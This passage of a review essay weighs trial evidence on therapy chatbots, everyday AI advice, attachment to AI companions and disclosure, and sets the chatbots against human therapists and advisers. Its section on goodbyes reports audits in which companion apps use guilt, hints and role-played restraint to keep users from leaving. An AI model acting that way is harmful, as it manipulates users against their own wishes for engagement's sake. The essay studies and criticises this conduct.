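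Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% from their starting point over eight weeks. People on the waiting list, who did not use the chatbot, improved by more than half as much over the same period.

Therabot's users spent an average of about six hours with it, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions, and sent about 260 messages each. They rated their working alliance with it at 3.59 on a five-point scale, similar to how outpatients in other research rated their alliance with human therapists. The trial did not assign anyone to a human therapist.

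Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. But at the same rate of safety concerns per user, staff at a service with 100,000 users would have to step in about 14,000 times in two months. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

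Dartmouth paid for the trial, and the chatbot's developers ran it. Participants knew whether they had access to the chatbot, and about 27% were already receiving other treatment.

### What a waiting list leaves out

People often volunteer for a trial when they feel at their worst, and many would recover somewhat anyway. Comparing treated people with a waiting list lets researchers subtract that recovery, but it doesn't show which part of the treatment helped. Therabot's users had daily prompts, hours of responsive conversation and the expectation that a new treatment would work, any of which might have helped without the CBT. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they know treatment is coming, which would make the treatment look better than it is.

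The comparison also does not support Jacobson's statement that the results match those of the best outpatient therapy, because he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's summary recommends that future trials compare Therabot with an active alternative and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

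How much people improve on a waiting list can also vary a great deal. Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026), in *Anna vs. Judith*, randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder to one of two AI therapies or to a waiting list for four weeks. Both AIs ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One used CBT and the other used psychodynamic therapy, which looks for hidden feelings and repeated patterns in relationships. Symptoms fell by 0.72 standard deviations with the CBT version and 0.79 with the psychodynamic one, but they also fell by 0.54 on the waiting list, so neither therapy was significantly better than waiting. A month later, the psychodynamic version was significantly better than the waiting list (d = 0.65), but the CBT version was not (d = 0.51). With about 34 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

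### A therapy app against ordinary ChatGPT

A trial is a better test when the comparison group also has something to do. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 English-speaking adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an AI app that guides users towards small practical solutions. Another had nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT, treating it as a therapist, and the third had no chatbot.

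Depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind, and 0.44 more with ChatGPT, than in the group that had no chatbot. These differences, 2.7 and 2.5 points, are both below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest difference a patient would notice. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between them.

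These participants were not having psychiatric treatment, so the trial is a better guide to how chatbots affect ordinary users than to how they affect patients. Between 35% and 40% of each group did not complete the final questionnaires. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so there was a commercial interest, but the result did not favour ChatMind. If a free general chatbot works as well as a therapy app, people have little reason to pay for the app unless it is safer.

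Students seem to benefit less. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues gave about half of 486 undergraduates at three American institutions a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks, while the rest waited. The app's chatbot suggested exercises such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. By the sixth week, the Flourish group reported more positive feelings than the waiting group (d = 0.33) and small improvements in belonging, resilience and loneliness. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

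Students received course credit for completing the last survey, and 70% to 74% of each group did so. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third owns shares in it. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes and found six positive results, most of which only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would normally produce fewer, but students who expected a well-being app to help could easily have reported gains this small.

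Pooled results are also modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 people and found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups. Eight studies of anxiety, with 1,161 people, found almost no effect (0.03), so Therabot's large effect on anxiety is unusual. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that the scripted chatbot Woebot reduced students' depression by about 0.44 standard deviations in its first trial. ChatGPT had the same effect in Kuta's trial, although Woebot's control group received information to read.

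Few trials run long enough to show whether the benefit lasts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety after three months, though that review did not separate scripted chatbots from generative ones. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms for up to 12 months. Their symptoms fell, but the study had no control group, so some or all of the improvement could have happened anyway.

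### AI feedback against a therapist's feedback

None of these trials compared a chatbot with a human therapist, and such comparisons are still rare. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) came close by comparing AI and human feedback in an online course. The trial enrolled 263 adults in Sweden, most of whom took a nine-week CBT course and received about one written message a week on their exercises. Half of those who got feedback received it from 13 human therapists, ten of them psychology students in their last term of clinical training. The other half received messages that an OpenAI model had drafted and a licensed psychologist had checked. The researchers told some recipients the truth about the source and misled others. Another group took the course without feedback, and one more was on a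 waiting list.

Social anxiety fell a lot in both feedback groups. Final scores were 1.15 points higher (worse) with AI feedback on a 68-point scale, or 0.10 standard deviations. Before analysing the results, the researchers decided to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points. The confidence interval ran from 3.62 points in the AI's favour to 5.91 in the humans' favour, so they could not rule this out. They had planned to enrol 480 people but stopped early, and only 96 of the 176 people due feedback provided final scores. The trial had no specific grant, though one of the researchers has received fees from OpenAI.

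More important for therapists, feedback made no detectable difference. People who did the course alone finished with an average score of 24.4, compared with 26.2 for those who had feedback from either source. Course participants did far better than the waiting list (d = 1.23), so most of the benefit seems to have come from the course itself. This limits what the trial can show about AI replacing therapists, because a machine can easily match a human at a task that adds little. A weekly note, often from a student, is also much less than an hour with an experienced therapist.

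Participants' beliefs about who wrote their feedback didn't affect their recovery either. Before the trial, 74% had rated the course as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback, but those who thought AI wrote their feedback improved as much as those who thought a human did. The label effect found in experiments on single replies may therefore matter less for recovery than for ratings. The evidence is weak, though, because many participants doubted what the researchers had told them. Even those correctly told that a human wrote their feedback rated the likelihood of this at only 58 out of 100 on average.

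In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also examined whether a good working alliance helps people recover or recovery improves the alliance. Among 86 people with enough data, a stronger alliance in one phase of the course predicted slightly lower anxiety in the next, while anxiety didn't predict later alliance.

Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that scored a chatbot's CBT sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently adapt its techniques to the individual. The researchers did not measure whether clients got better, so the scores can't show how much this weakness matters.

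### Software with a human in support

Many proposals keep a therapist and use AI for part of the work. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz imagines a patient leaving a session with an exercise, such as facing something they fear, and a chatbot guiding them through it. The chatbot would complement the therapist because it would help during hours the therapist would not have worked.

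A therapist can also stay involved by checking feedback that an AI drafts, which can replace some of the therapist's work. Therapists usually spend about 20 minutes a week writing feedback to each patient in a guided online course, so 30 hours a week would cover 90 patients. If checking an AI draft took five minutes, the same hours would cover 360 patients, and a clinic with a fixed number of patients would need a quarter of the staff time for feedback. The five minutes is an assumption, but the Swedish psychologist never changed a message, which suggests that checking was quick.

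The trial is too small to show that a clinic could do without the psychologist. The 88 people assigned to AI feedback could have received at most about 800 messages in nine weeks. Even if they had received them all, finding no faults would be consistent with a true rate of one bad message in about 270. Therabot's staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages from users, and a psychologist could easily check 800 messages without finding an error that rare.

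Human contact might also keep people from dropping out. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which human support in text-based online treatment led to slightly better adherence and slightly lower symptoms than automated support. In their own trial, 55% of people who received feedback provided final scores, compared with 45% of those who worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was the same for human and AI feedback, at 48 out of 88 people in each group. Regular messages may keep some people going, but there was no sign in this trial that a human has to write them.

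Far more of the managers in De Haan's study took up a human coach than a chatbot, perhaps because an appointment with a person is a stronger commitment than a weekly message. The Therabot trial kept almost all its participants without appointments, but the chatbot sent daily prompts, and the participants had answered an advertisement for help with their symptoms.

Dropout can change how well a programme appears to work. Palmer (2025) evaluated a digital anxiety programme that combined software with some human support. Anxiety scores fell by 7.4 points among people who used the programme as intended, but by 5.4 when the analysis included everyone who started. Both analyses found that the programme was not meaningfully worse than face-to-face CBT. The researchers did not assign patients randomly but compared the programme's users with similar patients treated elsewhere, so differences between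 the groups could explain part of the result.

### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

Most people who take a personal question to a chatbot don't have a diagnosis and aren't following a course. The largest trial of everyday advice comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK, through Prolific in July 2025 for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025).

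Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about a problem in that area. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed their problem, and the researchers varied whether they told GPT-4o to emphasise safety, whether they told it to give specific advice, and whether they gave it the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

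Two to three weeks later, 95% of the participants answered a second survey. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. GPT-4o also gave advice to people who talked about a hobby, such as recommending a game, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it. The gap of 16 percentage points is a better measure than the headline 75% of how much more readily people act on personal advice, though it too is based on self-reports. Participants weren't asked whether they would have done the same without the AI, so somebody who was already planning to speak to their manager could truthfully report following the advice to do so.

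People followed the chatbot's advice on serious matters almost as readily as on trivial ones. Of those who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. The rate did not fall significantly when the advice was harder to reverse or had bigger consequences. Religious believers, younger people and frequent chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. The finding about believers matters to clergy, because believers are the people most likely to go to them for advice instead.

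The advice didn't make people happier. Luettgau and colleagues combined about ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and social life into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about a hobby. By the second survey, the two groups no longer differed, and both had returned to roughly their starting scores. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so people who act on suggestions may tend to report feeling better whatever the advice is about.

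Between 6% and 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, at similar rates whichever conversation they had, so the averages don't mask a group that the advice harmed. A separate program blocked potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial can't show how safe GPT-4o is without that filter.

### What personal details added

Half of the people who discussed a problem talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their demographic details, such as age, their questionnaire results and their answers about the problem. Of these, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose version had no such information. They also had slightly higher well-being at the second survey than people who got unpersonalised advice, but not higher than people who had talked about hobbies.

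Personal details made advice more persuasive without making it clearly more useful than a pleasant chat. This is relevant to tarot readers, whose clients pay to hear what the cards mean for their own situation. Luettgau and colleagues suggest the effect might be larger for a chatbot that remembers months of conversations, though the trial didn't test memory. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the AI had flattered them more. Flattery may make people compliant, or the AI may praise people more when they like its suggestions.

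The AI Security Institute ran the study. Two of the researchers had links to Limbic, which sells AI tools to mental health services. The result favours Limbic's commercial interests because it suggests that a general chatbot is not enough, but the full comparison with a control group makes it hard to attribute the finding to bias.

### Treatment and everyday advice

The two best-known trials seem to disagree, but they asked different questions:

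| | Therabot | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 210 US adults with significant symptoms | 2,302 UK adults from the general public |
| Time with the AI | About six hours over several weeks | 20 minutes, once |
| Comparison | Waiting list | A chat with the same AI about a hobby |
| Last measurement | After eight weeks | After two to three weeks |
| Result | Symptoms fell more than on the waiting list | No lasting difference in well-being |

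The choice of comparison could account for much of the disagreement. Therabot's result includes any benefit a lonely or anxious person gets from six hours of attentive conversation. The AI Security Institute's control removes the effect of conversation with a friendly AI, leaving only what the personal advice adds. If a comparison group of depressed people had talked to a chatbot about gardening for six hours and their scores had fallen by 5 points, Therabot's advantage after four weeks would have been about 1 point instead of 3.5. No one has run that trial. In Kuta's trial, a chatbot with a therapeutic method did no better than one without, which fits this explanation, but both groups talked about their troubles.

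The trials also differed in their participants and in the amount of conversation. People who already feel well have little room to improve on a well-being questionnaire, and few therapists would expect one 20-minute session to make a large difference. The AI Security Institute's trial therefore doesn't show that chatbots can't help people with depression, nor does Therabot's show that asking ChatGPT about a difficult boss improves health.

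The Therabot trial is more relevant to therapists, who treat people with symptoms over weeks or months. The AI Security Institute's trial is closer to a single consultation with a tarot reader or member of the clergy about a marriage or a job. Coaching falls somewhere between the two, since coaches give everyday advice but usually over several sessions.

Chatbots can compete with these human advisers even without a lasting benefit. No participant talked to a human adviser, and 20 minutes with a vicar might also leave well-being unchanged three weeks later. Many clients don't judge an adviser by lasting well-being anyway. A tarot client who leaves a reading with a decision made, or in a better mood for the evening, may feel that it was worth the money. A chatbot whose advice three-quarters of users report acting on can offer much the same. A direct test would add two groups to the AI Security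 Institute's design, one that spends the 20 minutes with an experienced human adviser and one that has no conversation.

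## Studies of attachment to AI companions

Therapists and coaches expect their clients to leave eventually. People mostly use AI companions for the relationship itself, which has no planned end, and the company earns more the longer they stay. Researchers who study companions therefore measure attachment and loneliness as well as symptoms, and some have followed users for a year.

### How an attachment forms

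The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers. The theory lists four signs of attachment: a person tries to stay close to someone, feels distress when separated from them, turns to them for comfort, and gains enough security from them to go out and do other things. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four.

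The evidence for closeness and distress is the strongest. In a study De Freitas co-wrote, active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any app, brand, car or game character, though less than a pet. People who had tried Replika and left didn't take part. The evidence for the fourth sign is thinner, as De Freitas concedes. In one survey of American teenagers, 18% used companions to practise social interactions, which doesn't show that they became more confident with people.

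Attachment seems to start with availability. In interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked and others talked to it before bed. Users then come to feel that the companion understands them. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.ai. Users who believed their companion had abilities such as planning and memory were more likely to feel they had a relationship with it. Those who felt this engaged with it more, and those who engaged more were more attached and more dependent.

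Everyone answered the survey once, so this order comes from theory, not from observing relationships over time. When Hwang and colleagues reversed the two middle steps, about half the links remained significant, so frequent talking may also make a companion seem more understanding. They then asked some of the same users to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain new chatbot. From the second week, the chatbot was given the text of earlier conversations. From the third week, users' ratings of it began to converge with their ratings of their own companion. The 110 people who started were already used to confiding in software, which may explain why the ratings began to converge so soon.

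In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested the effects of memory and warmth separately. Their 2,028 British participants, whose answers also produced AISI's 33% figure for emotional use, talked to Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomised whether the model could see earlier chats, and whether people discussed personal matters or British politics.

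Memory had surprisingly little effect on how attached participants became, although they noticed it, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it could see earlier chats and 33 when it couldn't. Warmth raised participants' feeling of being understood by 10 points on a 100-point scale and their sadness at the end of conversations by 6. Among models without memory, warm ones also seemed more personalised than cold ones. Remembered details may therefore matter mainly as a sign of interest, which a warm manner can also give, although a companion that remembers several years of someone's life might have a larger effect.

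Reliance depended more on the topic of conversation. Kirk and colleagues counted people as more reliant if they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions or acted on its advice. People who discussed personal topics scored 7 points higher than those who discussed political ones in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth.

Over the same month, the warm models became less enjoyable. Their lead over the cold models in ratings of how engaging they were fell from 11 points to 4, and participants felt less understood each week even as their sadness at parting grew. Most of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some of it may have been regret at the end of a pleasant routine.

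About 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues regard this as an early signal of dependence, comparing it to addictions in which craving outlasts pleasure. They estimate that combining a warm model with personal topics produces this pattern in one additional person for every 11 users. The pattern also appeared among people who discussed politics with a cold model, so some of the 23% is probably random variation.

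Participants liked moderately warm models best and also became most attached to them, so a company that trains its models on users' immediate preferences may increase attachment without intending to. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

### Loneliness after an hour and after a month

Companions can relieve loneliness for a short time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to a chatbot. A session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. People in a week-long version felt less lonely after each daily conversation, but the gains didn't accumulate from one day to the next. The researchers also compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy,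 and concluded that companions help mainly by making people feel heard.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at risk of loneliness. Each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student were less lonely on day 15. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood more than the journal did, but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

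The results differ mostly because the researchers asked at different times. De Freitas measured loneliness just after a conversation, while the students answered after two weeks. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, thinks students lacked the chance to give the chatbot support as well as receive it, and they did reciprocate more often with a person. Another, simpler explanation is that students could meet a fellow student for lunch, and according to De Freitas, the paired students had met briefly before they started texting. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that companions could still help people with fewer opportunities to meet anyone, such as isolated older adults.

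*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

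The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano read this as a growing desire to connect with other people. But they didn't ask whose company or support participants wanted, so the answers could equally mean that Replika left a need unmet.

Users who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives were not linked to how humanlike they found it. This is a reason to be careful with testimonials from people who love their companions, since someone who sees a mind in the software may also credit it with improving their life.

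Four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents from the word-game group had kept playing, while only 22% of those from the Replika group had kept chatting. Replika was evidently not very habit-forming for people who had been told to use it. The trial does not show how many people who download a companion because they want one would stop using it.

The 981-person ChatGPT trial, which also measured people's willingness to confide in an AI, had a larger sample but no group without a chatbot. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Those who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, though these associations were small. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so someone going through a bad month might both have felt lonelier and talked for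 longer.

Kirk and colleagues randomised the AI's warmth and found no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). They did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations probably didn't harm them, but they may have missed a small benefit from discussing politics.

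### Lonely people choose companions

Surveys of people who use companions usually find that they are lonelier than other people. This would happen even if companions had no effect, as long as lonely people were more likely to start using them. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that half of the lonely people but only a tenth of the others take up a companion. Then 100 of the 180 users, or 56%, are lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else. If the companions ended the loneliness of 20 users, 44% of users would still be lonely, so a survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

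Following the same people over time helps with this problem. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunn and her colleague Folk studied more than 2,000 adults for a year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that participants answered four surveys and came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The study's evidence that chatbots worsen loneliness therefore rests on a single question about emotional isolation, and the analysis was exploratory. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots could be "social junk food" but warned against calling the pattern a spiral, because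 something else in people's lives could be causing both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start later confided in them more and used them more for companionship. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who still used it, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217.

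Zhang and colleagues also found that heavier users at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They interpret this as companions displacing human company. The link is weak, with a standardised effect of only about −0.02 for the path from chatbot use through lost company to well-being. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so someone who had lost a job or moved to a new city might have started seeing fewer people first and turned to Character.AI afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which covers a survey from the same laboratory, reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions.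 Prior loneliness would affect these users most.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares what people wrote on Reddit before and after they took up Replika. The researchers identified 3,451 users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these users with similar people who used other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI, and compared how each group's language changed. For example, if posts expressing loneliness rose from 5% to 8% among Replika users and from 5% to 6% among the matched group, the method would attribute two of the three percentage points to Replika.

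Replika users went on to write more about grief and other people, and their posts contained more language suggesting loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching can account for differences that show in earlier posts, but not for an event that prompts someone to download Replika, such as a divorce. Yuan and colleagues also dated each person's use of Replika from their first post about it, which could come months after they began using it. They found these users through posts from January 2023 onwards, and the company removed a popular feature that February. Some people probably joined the forum to complain or grieve, which would raise the grief figures regardless of how Replika had affected their loneliness.

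In the 18 interviews that accompany the study, users described becoming curious, then confiding more, then bonding. They valued having their feelings validated and having a place to rehearse difficult conversations, but some came to rely on the companion too much or withdrew from other people.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from the Reddit community of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members. Relationships with chatbots often developed unintentionally out of practical use. Some members wore wedding rings, and one described choosing an engagement ring with a chatbot called Kasper after five months of dating. Members reported less loneliness and better mental health more often than harm, though some reported emotional dependence.

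Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied the community's highest-ranked posts, which show what its members like to read. The forum exists to support relationships with AI companions, so someone whose marriage ended over a chatbot would be less likely to post there or to get many votes. A language model classified the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's. The study gives a good account of how these relationships look to people who are happy in them, but its figures can't show how common happiness is among everyone who has one.

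### When the company changes the companion

Users who become attached to a companion depend on a company to keep running it in the same form. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, which many users had made part of their relationships. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users described their companions as "cold" and "lobotomized". When another app, Soulmate, closed later that year, users held digital funerals. The paper also cites Character.AI's ban on minors as a necessary safety measure that caused distress.

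De Freitas summarises a comparison of Reddit posts written after the Replika change with posts written after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. After both changes, users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health, especially those who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner. The reaction to the Replika change was stronger, as one would expect if people grow more attached to a product sold as a partner.

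OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers because users objected to its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English-speaking one who felt they had lost a companion. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), many posts concerned work rather than grief, because people had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o and then lost it without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted some 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The largest group of themes, about 30%, covered users' experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI.

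On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time with 15 days' notice. The company justified this by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The share was higher among people who could choose the model, because free users had no access to it after August. The GPT-5.1 models followed on 11 March, only about four months after their release (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

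*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to preserve a companion by writing instructions to restore its old personality or by moving it to another company's chatbot. A client whose therapist retires can't do this, but can find another human therapist, whose manner won't change overnight because of a software update.

There is very little evidence about how service outages affect users. Kirk and colleagues mention only circumstantial reports of distress. Their own trial comes closer to a controlled test of loss, because every participant knew when access would end. When offered the chance to say goodbye to the AI, 44% took the extra time to do so. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

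A software company can end or alter an AI companion's relationship with all its users at once. Users who turn to friends they met in a forum for the app will find that those friends have suffered the same loss. Human companions also move away, fall ill or die, but a home-care worker who leaves affects perhaps ten clients, and the agency can introduce a replacement to each of them.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem, that a companion may have no natural end. It quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. One remedy it considers is based on the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet, some of which grew up, found a partner and left. The paper is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether such an ending would hurt less.

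### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some companions make it harder to leave even a single conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two researchers checked 200 replies from each app for emotional pressure, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or role-play in which the companion physically held the user back.

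Five of the six apps used such pressure, in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, or 37.4% across the five. The sixth, Flourish, never used it. A public benefit corporation runs Flourish, which is the well-being app that Cachia and colleagues tested with students. The behaviour seems to be the default in the other five apps, since four messages are too few for an attachment to form.

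The audit doesn't show that the companies planned the clinging replies. On several of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover might cling to any user. A model may also have learned that clinging replies keep people talking, without anyone asking for them. Either way, the companies can see the replies and, as Flourish's record suggests, could stop them.

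De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages, average | Further time, average |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
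| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every kind of pressure to stay kept people longer than a polite goodbye did. The most effective reply added less than a minute and a half, though this was a large increase in relative terms. About three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many replied only out of politeness. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither effect.

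The result on guilt fits poorly with De Freitas's later theory that when a companion acts distressed, it triggers the user's urge to care for it, so leaving feels like abandoning someone. The theory could still be right about long relationships, since few people would feel responsible for a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. Repeating the experiment with people who have used the same companion for months would test this.

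Companion companies have a financial reason to keep people talking. Scientific American reports that fees tend to be $10 to $20 a month and that Replika charges for the status of partner or spouse. Apps that show advertisements also earn from time spent in the app. Advertising alone doesn't explain the audit's results, though, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carry it and Chai used the least pressure of the five. With a flat subscription, the company gains from an extra minute only if it makes the user more likely to renew. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that pressure also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. Companies may therefore earn more when a companion hints at unfinished news than when it pleads with the user to stay.

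### Paid human companions want return visits too

Human companions also earn more when clients come back. At $30 an hour, a home-care companion who visits one person for two hours three times a week earns $180 a week from that client. If she has ten such clients, losing one costs her a tenth of her income, whereas a company with 100,000 subscribers loses a tiny fraction of its income when one leaves. She therefore has a much stronger reason than the company to discourage any one client from saying goodbye. A tarot reader who sells monthly mentoring is in a similar position.

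A human companion gains nothing from making clients want more of her time once her hours are full. An app has no such limit, because a chatbot can serve every client at once, at any hour, for very little money. A company can also test ten different farewells on thousands of users and keep whichever delays them longest, while a human companion has only her own experience to learn from. Her sadness when a client leaves may be real, and a client who feels pressured can complain to the agency or a relative.

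There seems to be no audit of how paid human companions respond to goodbyes, so nobody knows whether they use guilt more or less often than the five apps, which used it in 37% of replies. Researchers could ask clients to record their goodbyes with a companion for a month, then sort the companion's replies into the same six categories. They would also have to consider the client's circumstances, because "Stay a bit longer" may be good advice from someone who can see that the client hasn't eaten.

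## Evidence on disclosure and confidentiality

Users of AI companions often confide in them, and a company receives what they say in writing. Disclosure, telling a listener private facts or feelings about oneself, is also essential to therapy and confession and helps most tarot readings. Many people believe that we tell machines more than we tell each other. The usual evidence is a 2014 experiment.

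### A virtual interviewer and a listener next door

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen. She asked where they came from, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally what they were proud of. The researchers told some participants that software controlled her and others that a colleague in another room was watching and choosing her lines. A person controlled her in some interviews and software did in the rest, regardless of what the researchers had told the participants.

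People who believed software controlled the interviewer averaged 16.5 on a questionnaire about fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person did. The first group also tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether software or a person was actually in control made no difference. The paper gives an effect size of 0.75 for fear, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers excluded more than a third of the participants, many of them for misidentifying who controlled the interviewer.

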